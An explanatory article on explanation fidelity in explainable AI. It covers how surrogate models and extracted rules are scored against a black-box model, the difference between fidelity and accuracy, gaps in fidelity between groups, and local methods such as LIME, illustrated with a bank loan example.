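# Explanation fidelity: when a simplified explanation is taken for the whole model

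## What it means to explain a model, and what fidelity is

Explanation fidelity is the degree to which a simplified account of a model matches what the model does. It is a topic in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to help people understand the outputs of complicated models.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that has several thousand parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model's output for one applicant is "refuse". Nobody can read several thousand numbers and come away with a reason, so the bank hands out a summary:

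1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The applicant reads these lines to find out what to change before trying again. A client, such as a second bank that may license the model, reads them to judge whether the model is sensible. A supervisor at the financial regulator reads them to check that the model does not rely on anything unlawful. All three draw conclusions about several thousand parameters from three lines of text, and those conclusions are only as reliable as the match between the lines and the model.

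### Black boxes, surrogates and rules

A black box is a model whose inner workings people cannot see or cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The applicant faces both obstacles, while the bank's own staff face only the complexity.

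Rudin notes that an "explanation" of a black box usually means a second model that replicates most of the first one's behaviour. This second model is usually called a surrogate. It is simpler than the black box, fitted to its outputs and shown in its place. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin instead prefers an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly. If the bank made its decisions using only the three lines above, there would be no surrogate and so no fidelity to measure.

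Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs, and the bank's three lines are worded as one. A local explanation covers one input and others close to it, such as this applicant and applicants much like her. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) compares a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without trying to pass on everything she knows about medicine.

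Explanations also differ in form. A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, it might give debts −0.30, income +0.05 and years in current job +0.02. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes most attributions as local, though analysts can average many of them into a rough global ranking of features.

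Rules can be ordered or unordered, and the two arrangements look alike on the page. The bank's summary is a rule list (also "decision list"), in which the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Line 2 would be misleading if read alone, because an applicant with a guarantor and debts at 50% of income is approved under line 1. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that understanding any one rule in a list means reasoning about all the rules before it. In a decision set, which is unordered, each rule has to state all of its own conditions, so line 2 would become "if the applicant has no guarantor and debts exceed 40% of income, refuse".

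Decision sets are easier to read one rule at a time, but two rules with different outputs may apply to the same person, or no rule may apply. Lakkaraju and Caruana's method resolves an overlap by using the rule that agrees with the black box at the higher rate, and it gives every uncovered case the black box's majority output among such cases. These choices are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the rules does not see them. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) makes the stronger criticism that most methods for learning "unordered" rules impose an implicit order.

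### How a surrogate is made

The recipe is short. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set it out for global and local surrogates alike, and for the bank's model it would go like this:

- Collect a set of inputs. These can be past loan applications, or artificial ones that the analyst generates.
- Run the black box on every input and record its output, "approve" or "refuse".
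- Choose a family of simple models, such as lists of at most three rules, and find the member of the family whose outputs best match the recorded ones.

To build a local surrogate, the analyst follows the same procedure but draws the inputs from around the case in question and may give the closest ones more weight.

The surrogate learns from the model's decisions, not from data on whether past borrowers repaid. The analyst also chooses the length of the summary. In Lakkaraju and Caruana's method, the user sets the maximum number of rules and the maximum number of conditions per rule before the fitting starts. A three-line summary is therefore not evidence that the model follows three rules or anything close to that, since the analyst may only have asked for three.

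Lakkaraju and Caruana observe that a decision tree with a hundred levels cannot count as interpretable, even though trees are readable in principle. They describe fidelity and interpretability as competing objectives, since fidelity requires detail and nuance while interpretability requires simplicity. Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third objective to balance, coverage, which is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. On a smaller region of inputs, a surrogate of the same size can usually match the model better, or a smaller surrogate can match it equally well. But the explanation then applies to fewer inputs, and one that covers very few is close to useless even if it is accurate and readable.

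### Fidelity as a number

The same trade-off appears in the formal definitions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) describes an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates a black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of inputs, and uses separate measures for the error and for the complexity. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the fitting step as a search for the explanation with the smallest expected error relative to the black box, where the expectation runs over a stated distribution of inputs. Turning that error around gives a definition of fidelity. For a black box $B$, an explanation $E$ and a distribution of inputs $p$:

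$$\text{fidelity}_p(E) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[d(E(x), B(x))\big]$$

Here $d$ is the disagreement on a single input. When the outputs are labels such as "approve" and "refuse", $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ, and fidelity is the probability that the explanation and the model give the same answer on an input drawn from $p$. The analyst estimates this probability by counting matches on a sample. If the three-line summary matches the model's answer on 930 of 1,000 past applications, its fidelity on that sample is 0.93.

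When a model outputs a quantity, such as a price or a risk score, researchers need another measure of disagreement, and their conventions vary enough to confuse readers who compare papers. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for instance, reports fidelity as a loss, so a lower figure is better.

The subscript $p$ is the part people most often leave out when they quote a fidelity figure. Without it, "the explanation has 93% fidelity" is incomplete, just as "the train takes two hours" is incomplete without the route.

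### Fidelity is not accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model, or a surrogate, is right about the world. It is easy to confuse with fidelity because both are often percentages of correct answers, and the difference lies in what counts as correct. Take this pair:

- Model: refuse every applicant under 25.
- Surrogate: refuse every applicant under 25.

The surrogate's fidelity is 1 on any set of applicants. If under-25s actually repay as reliably as everyone else, the model is wrong about most of them, and the surrogate repeats every mistake. It is still a perfect explanation of the model, and a very useful one for the supervisor because it makes the fault easy to see. Rudin stresses that an explanation in this sense describes how a model works rather than how the world works.

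Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network on real data to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured the fit with $R^2$, the proportion of variation in one set of numbers that another set captures, where 1 is a perfect score. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs, for which the network scored 0.87. A linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate was faithful to the network but predicted costs less accurately than an equally simple model.

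A surrogate can also be more accurate than the network it imitates. In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both the network and its surrogate on the top tenth. The surrogate's predictions were closer to the true prices than the network's, although its fidelity was about the same as in the middle of the range. These are small networks on standard datasets, so the particular numbers will not carry over to other models. The experiments still show that a fidelity figure cannot replace an accuracy figure, whether the surrogate is less accurate than the network or more.

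### What one figure leaves open

Even if the bank publishes its figure of 0.93 and has counted honestly, readers still won't know which inputs it tested, on which of them the summary and the model disagree, or whether the model uses the same features as the summary.

Fidelity depends on which inputs it is measured on. The bank got 0.93 by counting matches on last year's applications. If it starts lending to students this year, that figure won't show how well the surrogate matches the model on them, because last year's applications included no one like them. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, fidelity was about 0.65 for both the middle of the income range and the top tenth, but only 0.289 for the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving in a highly nonlinear way on low-income homes. Part of it may instead come from $R^2$, which divides the error by the spread of the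 network's own outputs, so modest errors can produce a low score where those outputs vary little. Either way, someone who knew only the figure for the middle of the range could not have predicted which end would have lower fidelity.

The summary and the model gave different answers on 70 of the 1,000 applications. Those 70 might be spread across all kinds of applicants. Or they might all fall among 100 self-employed applicants. The summary would then match the model on every employed applicant but on only 30% of the self-employed, and its overall fidelity would still be 0.93. For a self-employed applicant, the summary would match the model less often than a coin toss would, and she couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

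An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use different features from the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The black box outputs 1 when $x_2$ is zero or more, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1$ is zero or more. The two features are perfectly correlated in the available data, so the outputs match on every input and fidelity is exactly 1, even though the model ignores $x_1$. If the features instead vary independently, and each is as likely to be negative as not, the outputs match half the time, which is no better than guessing.

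In the loan example, the model might depend on the number of open credit accounts and not on the ratio of debts to income. If people with many accounts nearly always have high debts, a summary based on debts will still score very well on fidelity. The refused applicant then pays her debts down to 35% of income, keeps her accounts open, applies again, and is refused again, although the summary predicted approval.

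Some researchers, including Dembinsky and colleagues, use "fidelity" only for explanations that reflect the model's true reasoning. It is clearer to use "fidelity" for matching the model's outputs and "internal fidelity" for matching the features or steps by which the model reaches them. Researchers have mostly measured agreement in outputs. For surrogates, Dembinsky and colleagues counted 34 publications that propose a way to measure agreement in outputs and 3 that propose one for agreement in internal workings.

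Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap without looking inside the model. They fit the explanation to minimize its worst-case error over a set of shifted inputs, in which a few features at a time move by a limited amount, rather than its average error on the original data alone. For models with numerical outputs, they prove that if the average worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, then changing any single feature within the permitted range moves the explanation and the model by amounts that differ, on average, by at most $2\epsilon$. This follows because the explanation is off, on average, by at most $\epsilon$ before the change and by at most $\epsilon$ after it. An explanation that tracked debts while the model tracked open accounts would fail this test, because the shifted inputs include applicants whose debts change while their accounts do not.

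### Simplification and its limits

An explanation can simplify a model without being faulty. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare surrogates to the approximate models that scientists routinely use. Newtonian physics is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it successfully because they know roughly where it stops working. They argue that a person can trust an approximation only if she knows where it is reliable, where it fails, and where its behaviour is uncertain. Without that knowledge, a local approximation is at best incomprehensible to her and at worst misleading.

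An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the black box behind them. Her argument is persuasive when readers cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their own case, but much less persuasive when they can, which depends on what the bank publishes alongside the rules. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a guide for practitioners, recommends always checking a surrogate tree with error measures, because there are few theoretical guarantees that it represents the model.

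An applicant or supervisor who sees only the three rules in the loan summary could reasonably take them for the whole model. An adequate statement of their limits would take about two more lines: the rules reproduce the model's decision for all 900 employed applicants in last year's sample but only 30 of the 100 self-employed ones, and the bank has not tested whether the model responds to debts as such. A self-employed applicant would then know to ask for a different explanation, and a supervisor would know which test to demand.

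## Measuring how closely a set of rules matches a model

Several of the tests a supervisor could demand come from rule extraction, which turns trained neural networks into readable rules. Researchers began this work in the late 1980s and settled on a standard set of measures in the 1990s. One is fidelity, and the others cover what it leaves out.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that researchers still use as a baseline. TREPAN turns a trained network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. Each path from the top question to an answer amounts to one if-then rule.

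An ordinary tree-learning program has less data to work with further down the tree, because each question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that fit the answers so far on a path and recording the network's outputs for them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. However, it draws each feature's value separately, so some generated inputs can be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

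To score the trees, Craven and Shavlik used real examples that they had kept out of training. They defined fidelity as the percentage of these test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification. They also capped each tree at 15 questions. The results on their four tasks were:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
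| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On the promoter task, which involves DNA, the tree matched the true answer slightly more often than it matched the network it came from.

At about the same time, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the usual way of measuring each one:

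- Fidelity is agreement with the network on test examples, as Craven and Shavlik measured it.
- Accuracy is agreement with the true answers on the same examples.
- Consistency holds if rules from different training sessions give the same classifications of the test examples.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Zhou's own contribution was to point out that fidelity and accuracy conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, adjusting the rules to match the network lowers their accuracy, while adjusting them to match the truth lowers their fidelity. Zhou advises ignoring fidelity if the rules are meant to be a readable replacement for the network, and ignoring accuracy if they are meant to help someone understand it. In the second case, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they can't be showing how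 the network works.

Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* applies the argument to systems that act in a changing environment, such as a program that drives a car. It cites an experiment in which the largest surrogate trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A surrogate that takes a different turn from the original then encounters situations that the original would never have encountered, so its fidelity depends on which of the two was driving when the analyst collected the inputs.

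### One summary, several scores

A small invented example is enough to show how the measures differ. A bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the bank publishes this summary: "Refuse if the debt ratio is above 0.4, otherwise approve." The refusal rule covers 80 people, of whom the model refuses 60. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Model refuses | Model approves | Total |
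|---|---|---|---|
| Summary predicts refusal | $a = 60$ | $b = 20$ | 80 |
| Summary predicts approval | $c = 40$ | $d = 880$ | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | $N = 1{,}000$ |

All of the common scores for labels come from these four cells:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (overall agreement) | $(a+d)/N$ | 94% |
| Precision of the refusal rule | $a/(a+b)$ | 75% |
| Coverage of the refusal rule | $(a+b)/N$ | 8% |
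| Share of the model's refusals captured | $a/(a+c)$ | 60% |
| Share of the model's approvals captured | $d/(b+d)$ | 97.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.63 |

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of the model's most common output. The model approves 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so the rule "approve everyone" has 90% fidelity, though it explains nothing about refusals. The debt rule's 94% is only four points higher. If a model refused 1% of applicants, "approve everyone" would have 99% fidelity.

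Cohen's kappa builds this comparison into the score. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the summary predicted just as many refusals but handed them out at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 0.08 \times 0.10 + 0.92 \times 0.90 = 0.836$$

This gives $\kappa = (0.94 - 0.836)/(1 - 0.836) \approx 0.63$. "Approve everyone" gets a kappa of exactly 0, and a perfect match gets 1. Kappa protects well against lopsided data, but a single number can't show whether the summary predicts too many refusals or too few.

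Precision and coverage describe a single rule. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists precision as the fidelity of an individual rule in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. Here, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 can learn from the precision that the model approves a quarter of the people whom the rule would refuse. (Anchor rules, which explain single decisions, come with a statistical guarantee on their precision.) Precision should be reported with coverage because it does not reflect the 40 refusals that the rule misses, and because an analyst can often raise it by narrowing the rule until it covers hardly anyone.

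Coverage has several meanings in this literature. The refusal rule covers 8% of applicants, but the summary as a whole covers everyone, because "otherwise approve" applies to the other 920. That line has a precision of 95.7%, but it also contains 40 of the 60 disagreements. *ExplainReduce*, which condenses many local explanations into a few, instead counts an input as covered if at least one explanation in the set comes close enough to the model's output. By that definition, the pair "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" has 100% coverage, since one of the two always matches. The method also returns a mapping from each input in its dataset to the explanation that fits best, and without it the coverage figure would mean little to a reader.

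The two shares captured, which researchers call per-class fidelity, are the most useful entries in the table for a refused applicant. The summary matches the model on 97.8% of approvals but only 60% of refusals, so four in ten refused applicants would read the published rule and conclude that the bank should have approved them. DFKI lists per-class fidelity as a measure for imbalanced data and notes that the analyst can define the classes by either the true labels or the black box's outputs. Given Zhou's argument, the outputs make more sense for an explanation.

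If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample of future applicants, the 95% confidence interval for overall fidelity is about 92% to 95%. The interval for the share of refusals captured is wider, about 50% to 69%, because the sample includes only 100 refusals. A bank that wants to make a claim about refused applicants has to test many more of them.

### When the disagreements fall on one group

In the earlier loan example, the disagreements could all have been among the self-employed. Here, suppose that 100 of the applicants are over 65 and that they account for 30 of the 60 disagreements. Fidelity is then 70% for the over-65s and about 97% (870 out of 900) for everyone else.

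Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two ways of expressing such a difference. With $F$ for overall fidelity, $F_j$ for fidelity in group $j$ and $G$ for the number of groups, they are:

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{j<k} |F_j - F_k|$$

The first measure is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, which in the example is 94 − 70 = 24 points. The second is the average difference between pairs of groups. The example has only two groups, so this is 96.7 − 70 = 26.7 points.

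These gaps matter to anyone who uses a summary to check a model for discrimination. The counts so far are compatible with this breakdown:

| | Model refuses | Summary predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 (100 people) | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| Everyone else (900 people) | 60 (6.7%) | 70 (7.8%) |

A supervisor who applies the published rule to the applicants finds refusal rates of 10% and 7.8%, which look nearly equal. The model's own rates are 40% and 6.7%, a sixfold difference that the rule does not show despite its 94% fidelity.

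Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relationship. Code refusal as 1 and approval as 0, and write the explanation's output as the model's output plus an error, $E(x) = B(x) + \epsilon(x)$. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

$$(\bar E_1 - \bar E_0) - (\bar B_1 - \bar B_0) = \bar\epsilon_1 - \bar\epsilon_0$$

where the bars are averages and the subscripts mark the two groups. The explanation therefore misstates the difference in refusal rates by exactly the difference in average error. In the example the average error is −0.30 for the over-65s and about +0.01 for everyone else, so the summary understates the difference by 31 points. The errors here have signs and can cancel. If the summary had wrongly predicted 15 refusals and 15 approvals among the over-65s, their refusal rate would come out right while 30 of the 100 people still got the wrong answer. An auditor who cares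 about group rates needs the signed errors, and an applicant who cares about her own case needs the plain count of disagreements.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how large the gaps get on four standard datasets: income (48,842 people), law students' bar exam results (20,427), deaths in intensive care (21,139) and reoffending (6,150). A neural network and a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model), each trained on half of each dataset, served as the black boxes. The researchers fitted the explanations on another 30%, tuned them on 10% and scored them on the last 10%, and repeated the whole procedure five times. Of the four explanation methods, LIME and SHAP explain single decisions, while a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) describe the whole model.

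Overall fidelity was above 84% for the local methods, but the gaps between groups varied widely. For the neural network trained on bar exam results, fidelity in the racial group with the lowest score was below the average by 21.4 points with LIME, 13.5 with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. On the reoffending data, no group was more than 0.9 points below the average with any of these three methods. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because it then reproduces the model's output by construction, but gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer features. In the intensive-care data, LIME's gaps also grew as they cut the number of features, so shortening an explanation can reduce its fidelity more for some groups than for others.

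The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. For the income network, LIME's fidelity was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, and 6.9 points below the average. Both figures can be true only if the sex with lower fidelity makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means the men.

The difference between the sexes also depended on the measure. For the tree that explained the intensive-care regression, it was 1.2 points in label agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC, which measures how closely the explanation's ranking of people matches the model's.

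The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Giving every group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reliably help, and in one case it made the gap clearly larger. A method that trains LIME's local models a second time, with extra weight on the examples they first got wrong, narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. These models are small by 2026 standards, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. But the experiment is good evidence that an average can't replace a breakdown by group, and producing the breakdown takes almost no extra work once the bank has the outputs.

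### Matching the scores

Many models produce a score and then convert it to a label. Suppose the bank's model outputs a probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. An explanation that gives 0.49 when the model gives 0.51 has the wrong label, even though its score is almost right. If the explanation gives 0.51 when the model gives 0.99, the labels match, but the explanation greatly understates the applicant's predicted risk.

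For scores, analysts often use $R^2$, the measure from Eshbaugh's experiments:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(B(x_i) - E(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(B(x_i) - \bar B\big)^2}$$

The denominator in $R^2$ is the error from always predicting the model's average score, so that baseline, like "approve everyone" for labels, ignores differences between applicants and has an $R^2$ of 0. A high $R^2$ is evidence that the rules' scores closely match the model's overall, but it is weak evidence that the labels match if many applicants score near the cut-off, where tiny errors flip decisions.

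Correlation is an even weaker measure of fidelity. An explanation that always outputs half the model's score has a correlation of 1 with it, but it refuses nobody when the cut-off is 0.5.

A study from 2026 deals with this by requiring several measures at once. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined large networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They tried to reproduce each network with a one-sentence rule. For the network TabICLv2, for example, the rule is to average the network's internal representations of the rows in each class and assign a new row to the class with the nearest average. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

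- Its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- Its labels agree with the network's at a kappa of 0.8 or more.
- It survives an intervention on the network that preserves only the components the rule names.

The rules met the joint standard on 43 of 49 datasets for TabICLv2 and on 40 of 49 for a second network, TabPFNv2. For a third, Mitra, the best rule had a correlation of 0.89, well above the cut-off, but was 4.5 points less accurate than the network, so Biloš and colleagues did not count it as faithful. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are conventional, and report that moving the first two by 0.05 in either direction changes the counts by only a few datasets. The bank's debt rule, with a kappa of 0.63, would not meet the joint standard.

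### Matching the features

The fourth condition covers more than outputs. TabPFNv2's rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the network's attention to each row at its ninth layer. When Biloš and colleagues made those weights uniform, the network's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class. So the network depends on the attention weights that the rule uses. They note that later parts of the network may still contribute on problems with many classes.

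This kind of test requires access to the model's insides, which a supervisor may not have. A cheaper way to estimate internal fidelity is to compute feature attributions for both the model and the surrogate on the same inputs and compare the features at the top. DFKI describes the usual score as the average overlap of the top $k$ features:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|T_k(B, x_i) \cap T_k(E, x_i)|}{k}$$

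Here $T_k(B, x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions for the model on input $x_i$, and $T_k(E, x_i)$ is the same set for the surrogate. If the model's top three for an applicant are open accounts, missed payments and debt ratio, and the surrogate's are debt ratio, income and missed payments, the overlap is 2/3. A low overlap may just mean that a summary uses few features. The bank's one-rule summary uses only one, so it can't score above 1/3 for $k = 3$, however good it is.

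A more serious weakness is that the attributions for the black box are themselves an explanation and may be unfaithful. A high overlap means that the attribution method gives similar results for the two models, which is some evidence that they work alike but not proof.

The catalogue also lists a comparison of counterfactuals, the smallest changes that would flip each model's decision. This comparison is closer to what the refused applicant wants. If the surrogate's decision flips when her debt ratio falls to 0.4, but the model's flips only when she closes two accounts, the comparison shows the mismatch directly.

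*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which high fidelity was a misleading measure of explanation quality when explanations were compared with a known ground truth. As the number of features grew, rule-based explainers failed to recover all of the features that belonged in the conditions. Stefanowski adds that too few datasets have precise annotations of what a correct explanation would contain, so researchers can rarely run this check.

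### Refitting and worst cases

The consistency criterion of Andrews and colleagues concerns whether the bank would get the same rule if it drew a different sample of applications and fitted the summary again. The standard measure is how often the two rules classify applicants the same way, which can miss important differences between them. Suppose the second fit produces "refuse if there are more than six open accounts", which also covers 80 people, 60 of whom the model refuses. Its fidelity is 94%, the same as the debt rule's. If 50 people are covered by both rules, the rules disagree on 30 + 30 = 60 applicants and agree on 94%. They are quite consistent by the standard measure, but a refused applicant would get completely different advice from each. Comparing the features and thresholds as well as the classifications would reveal this.

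A test can also vary the black box. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents a method for combining local explanations into rules, tests the method on 50 equally good black boxes per task and reports averages and standard deviations. This reduces the risk that the method scores well only because it happens to suit one network. It does not show that the rules describe any particular network correctly, since 50 equally accurate networks may well work in different ways.

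A third test, used in *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025), measures robustness by adding random noise to the test examples and counting how often the rules' predictions change. The test involves only the rules, so it doesn't measure how closely they match the model. If small changes in the input often change the model's predictions around a debt ratio of 0.4, they should also change the predictions of a faithful set of rules there.

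Another measure is the worst case, which for scores is the largest gap $|E(x) - B(x)|$ over some set of inputs. For labels, the equivalent is 1 if any applicant gets a different answer and 0 otherwise, so it shows only whether the match is perfect. A more informative version measures how low fidelity can fall when the mix of applicants changes. If the share of over-65s rises from 10% to 50%, and fidelity stays at 70% for them and 96.7% for everyone else, overall fidelity drops to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 96.7%, or about 83%.

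Testing a sample of cases can't guarantee that a summary matches the model in every case. If the bank checks 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no disagreement, it can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.3% for applicants like these. But there could still be a rare type of applicant for whom the summary is always wrong. Ruling that out requires a mathematical argument about the model or a check of every possible input.

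### How much fidelity another rule buys

The obvious way to improve a poor score is to add rules. To choose where to add them, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each end point of the tree by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. It then expands the end point with the largest product. In the loan summary, the product is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 for the refusal line and 0.92 × 0.043 = 0.04 for "otherwise approve". TREPAN would therefore expand the approval line first, even though that line has the higher precision. The two products add up to the total disagreement, 0.06, and each is the most that expanding its line could reduce that total.

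Gains like these usually shrink. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, fitted trees of increasing depth to several models of credit risk. For a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies an applicant by looking at the most similar past ones, the results were:

| Maximum depth | Nodes in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 111 | 94.0% |
| 8 | 235 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 337 | 99.6% |
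| 12 | 353 | 100% |

Di Castro and Bertini rightly conclude that users have plenty of room to give up a little fidelity for a simpler tree, but even the smallest of these trees is large. If every question has two answers, a tree with 111 nodes contains 56 rules, and one with 353 nodes contains 177. Their user study had five participants, all with machine learning experience, and two of them spent almost an hour exploring the credit data.

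The 100% figure also deserves some suspicion. In their pipeline the model's predictions go both to the tree that learns from them and to the step that scores the tree, and a deep enough tree can memorize almost any set of answers. Kopanja and colleagues likewise build their rules from the test data, so their fidelity figures are probably optimistic about new inputs. Craven and Shavlik's figures from the 1990s are more demanding in this respect. They too expected a trade-off, and gave TREPAN its size limit because an accurate description of some networks may take a very large tree. (A theorem of 2025 addresses whether a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere.)

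However, a longer list of rules does not always match the model more closely. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a network that classifies items by their features and their links to other items. Both methods have the same limit on tree depth. On the Cora dataset, the new method, AXSGC, reaches 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the older LogicXGNN reaches 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, AXSGC reaches 99.9% with 31 rules and LogicXGNN reaches 69.7% with 153. AXSGC builds its rules from conditions that are sufficient for the network's individual decisions, and these conditions seem to suit the network better. A long list of rules with poor fidelity may therefore be built from the wrong conditions, so it is worth trying another extraction method before concluding that the model is too complex to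 summarize.

The number of rules also doesn't fully reflect the effort of reading them, because rules vary in length. TREPAN's questions can take the form "are at least two of these three things true?", so its trees have fewer but longer questions. Its protein-coding trees averaged 10 questions containing a total of 36 conditions. Kopanja and colleagues therefore report the average length of a rule as well as the number of rules. They compared six extraction methods on eight datasets, with 100 runs each. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, their method CORTEX produced 12 rules with about four conditions each. RxREN produced fewer rules and REFNE produced shorter ones, but both did worse on every other measure. REFNE allows at most three features per rule, which the researchers say is why its rules don't cover all inputs.

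No extraction method is best on every measure. CORTEX was less robust to noise than the other tree-based methods. An earlier comparison, *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021), applied eight measures to five extraction methods and found too little evidence to call any of them superior.

Someone therefore has to decide which measures matter for a given reader. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, give that choice to the user, who sets the desired fidelity, coverage and length of each rule before the program generates any. This is sensible for a data scientist who can try several settings, but riskier when the bank chooses one setting and publishes the result. If the bank required every rule to have at least 80% fidelity, the debt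 rule would be dropped because its precision is 75%. The published summary would then be "approve everyone", which has 90% fidelity.

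## Explaining one decision: local models and anchor rules

The explanation "approve everyone" doesn't help an applicant whom the bank has refused. She only wants to know how the model treats her and people like her. A local explanation describes this, usually with a small linear model fitted around her case or with a rule whose conditions she meets and under which the model nearly always gives the same output.

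### A linear model fitted around one case

The best-known program for fitting a model around one case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It needs only the black box's outputs. For the refused applicant, it adapts the general surrogate recipe like this:

1. Generate a neighbourhood. LIME describes the applicant with yes/no features, such as "debt ratio above 0.4" and "no guarantor", and creates variants of her by switching some of these off at random.
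2. Run the bank's model on every variant and record its output, such as a probability of default.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from her.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs, and show her the coefficients.

Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, write the error that the last step tries to keep small as

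$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[B(z) - E(z')\big]^2$$

where $x$ is the applicant, $z$ is a variant of her, $z'$ is that variant's yes/no description and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. An error on a close variant therefore costs more than the same error on a distant one. The applicant ends up with a short list, perhaps "debt ratio above 0.4: +0.30; no guarantor: +0.15", which she reads as contributions to her predicted risk.

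Someone has to choose how much the variants differ from her and how fast the weights shrink. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that programs in this family differ mainly in these choices. The choices can determine the answer, even though they look like technical settings.

### How the neighbourhood decides the answer

Take a black box with a single input, $B(x) = x^3 - 3x$, and explain its output at $x = 0$. The curve falls between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and rises on both sides of that stretch. If the neighbourhood runs from $-r$ to $r$ and every point in it counts equally, the best straight line passes through zero with slope

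$$\frac{\int_{-r}^{r} x\,B(x)\,dx}{\int_{-r}^{r} x^2\,dx} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{5}r^5 - 2r^3}{\tfrac{2}{3}r^3} = \frac{3r^2}{5} - 3$$

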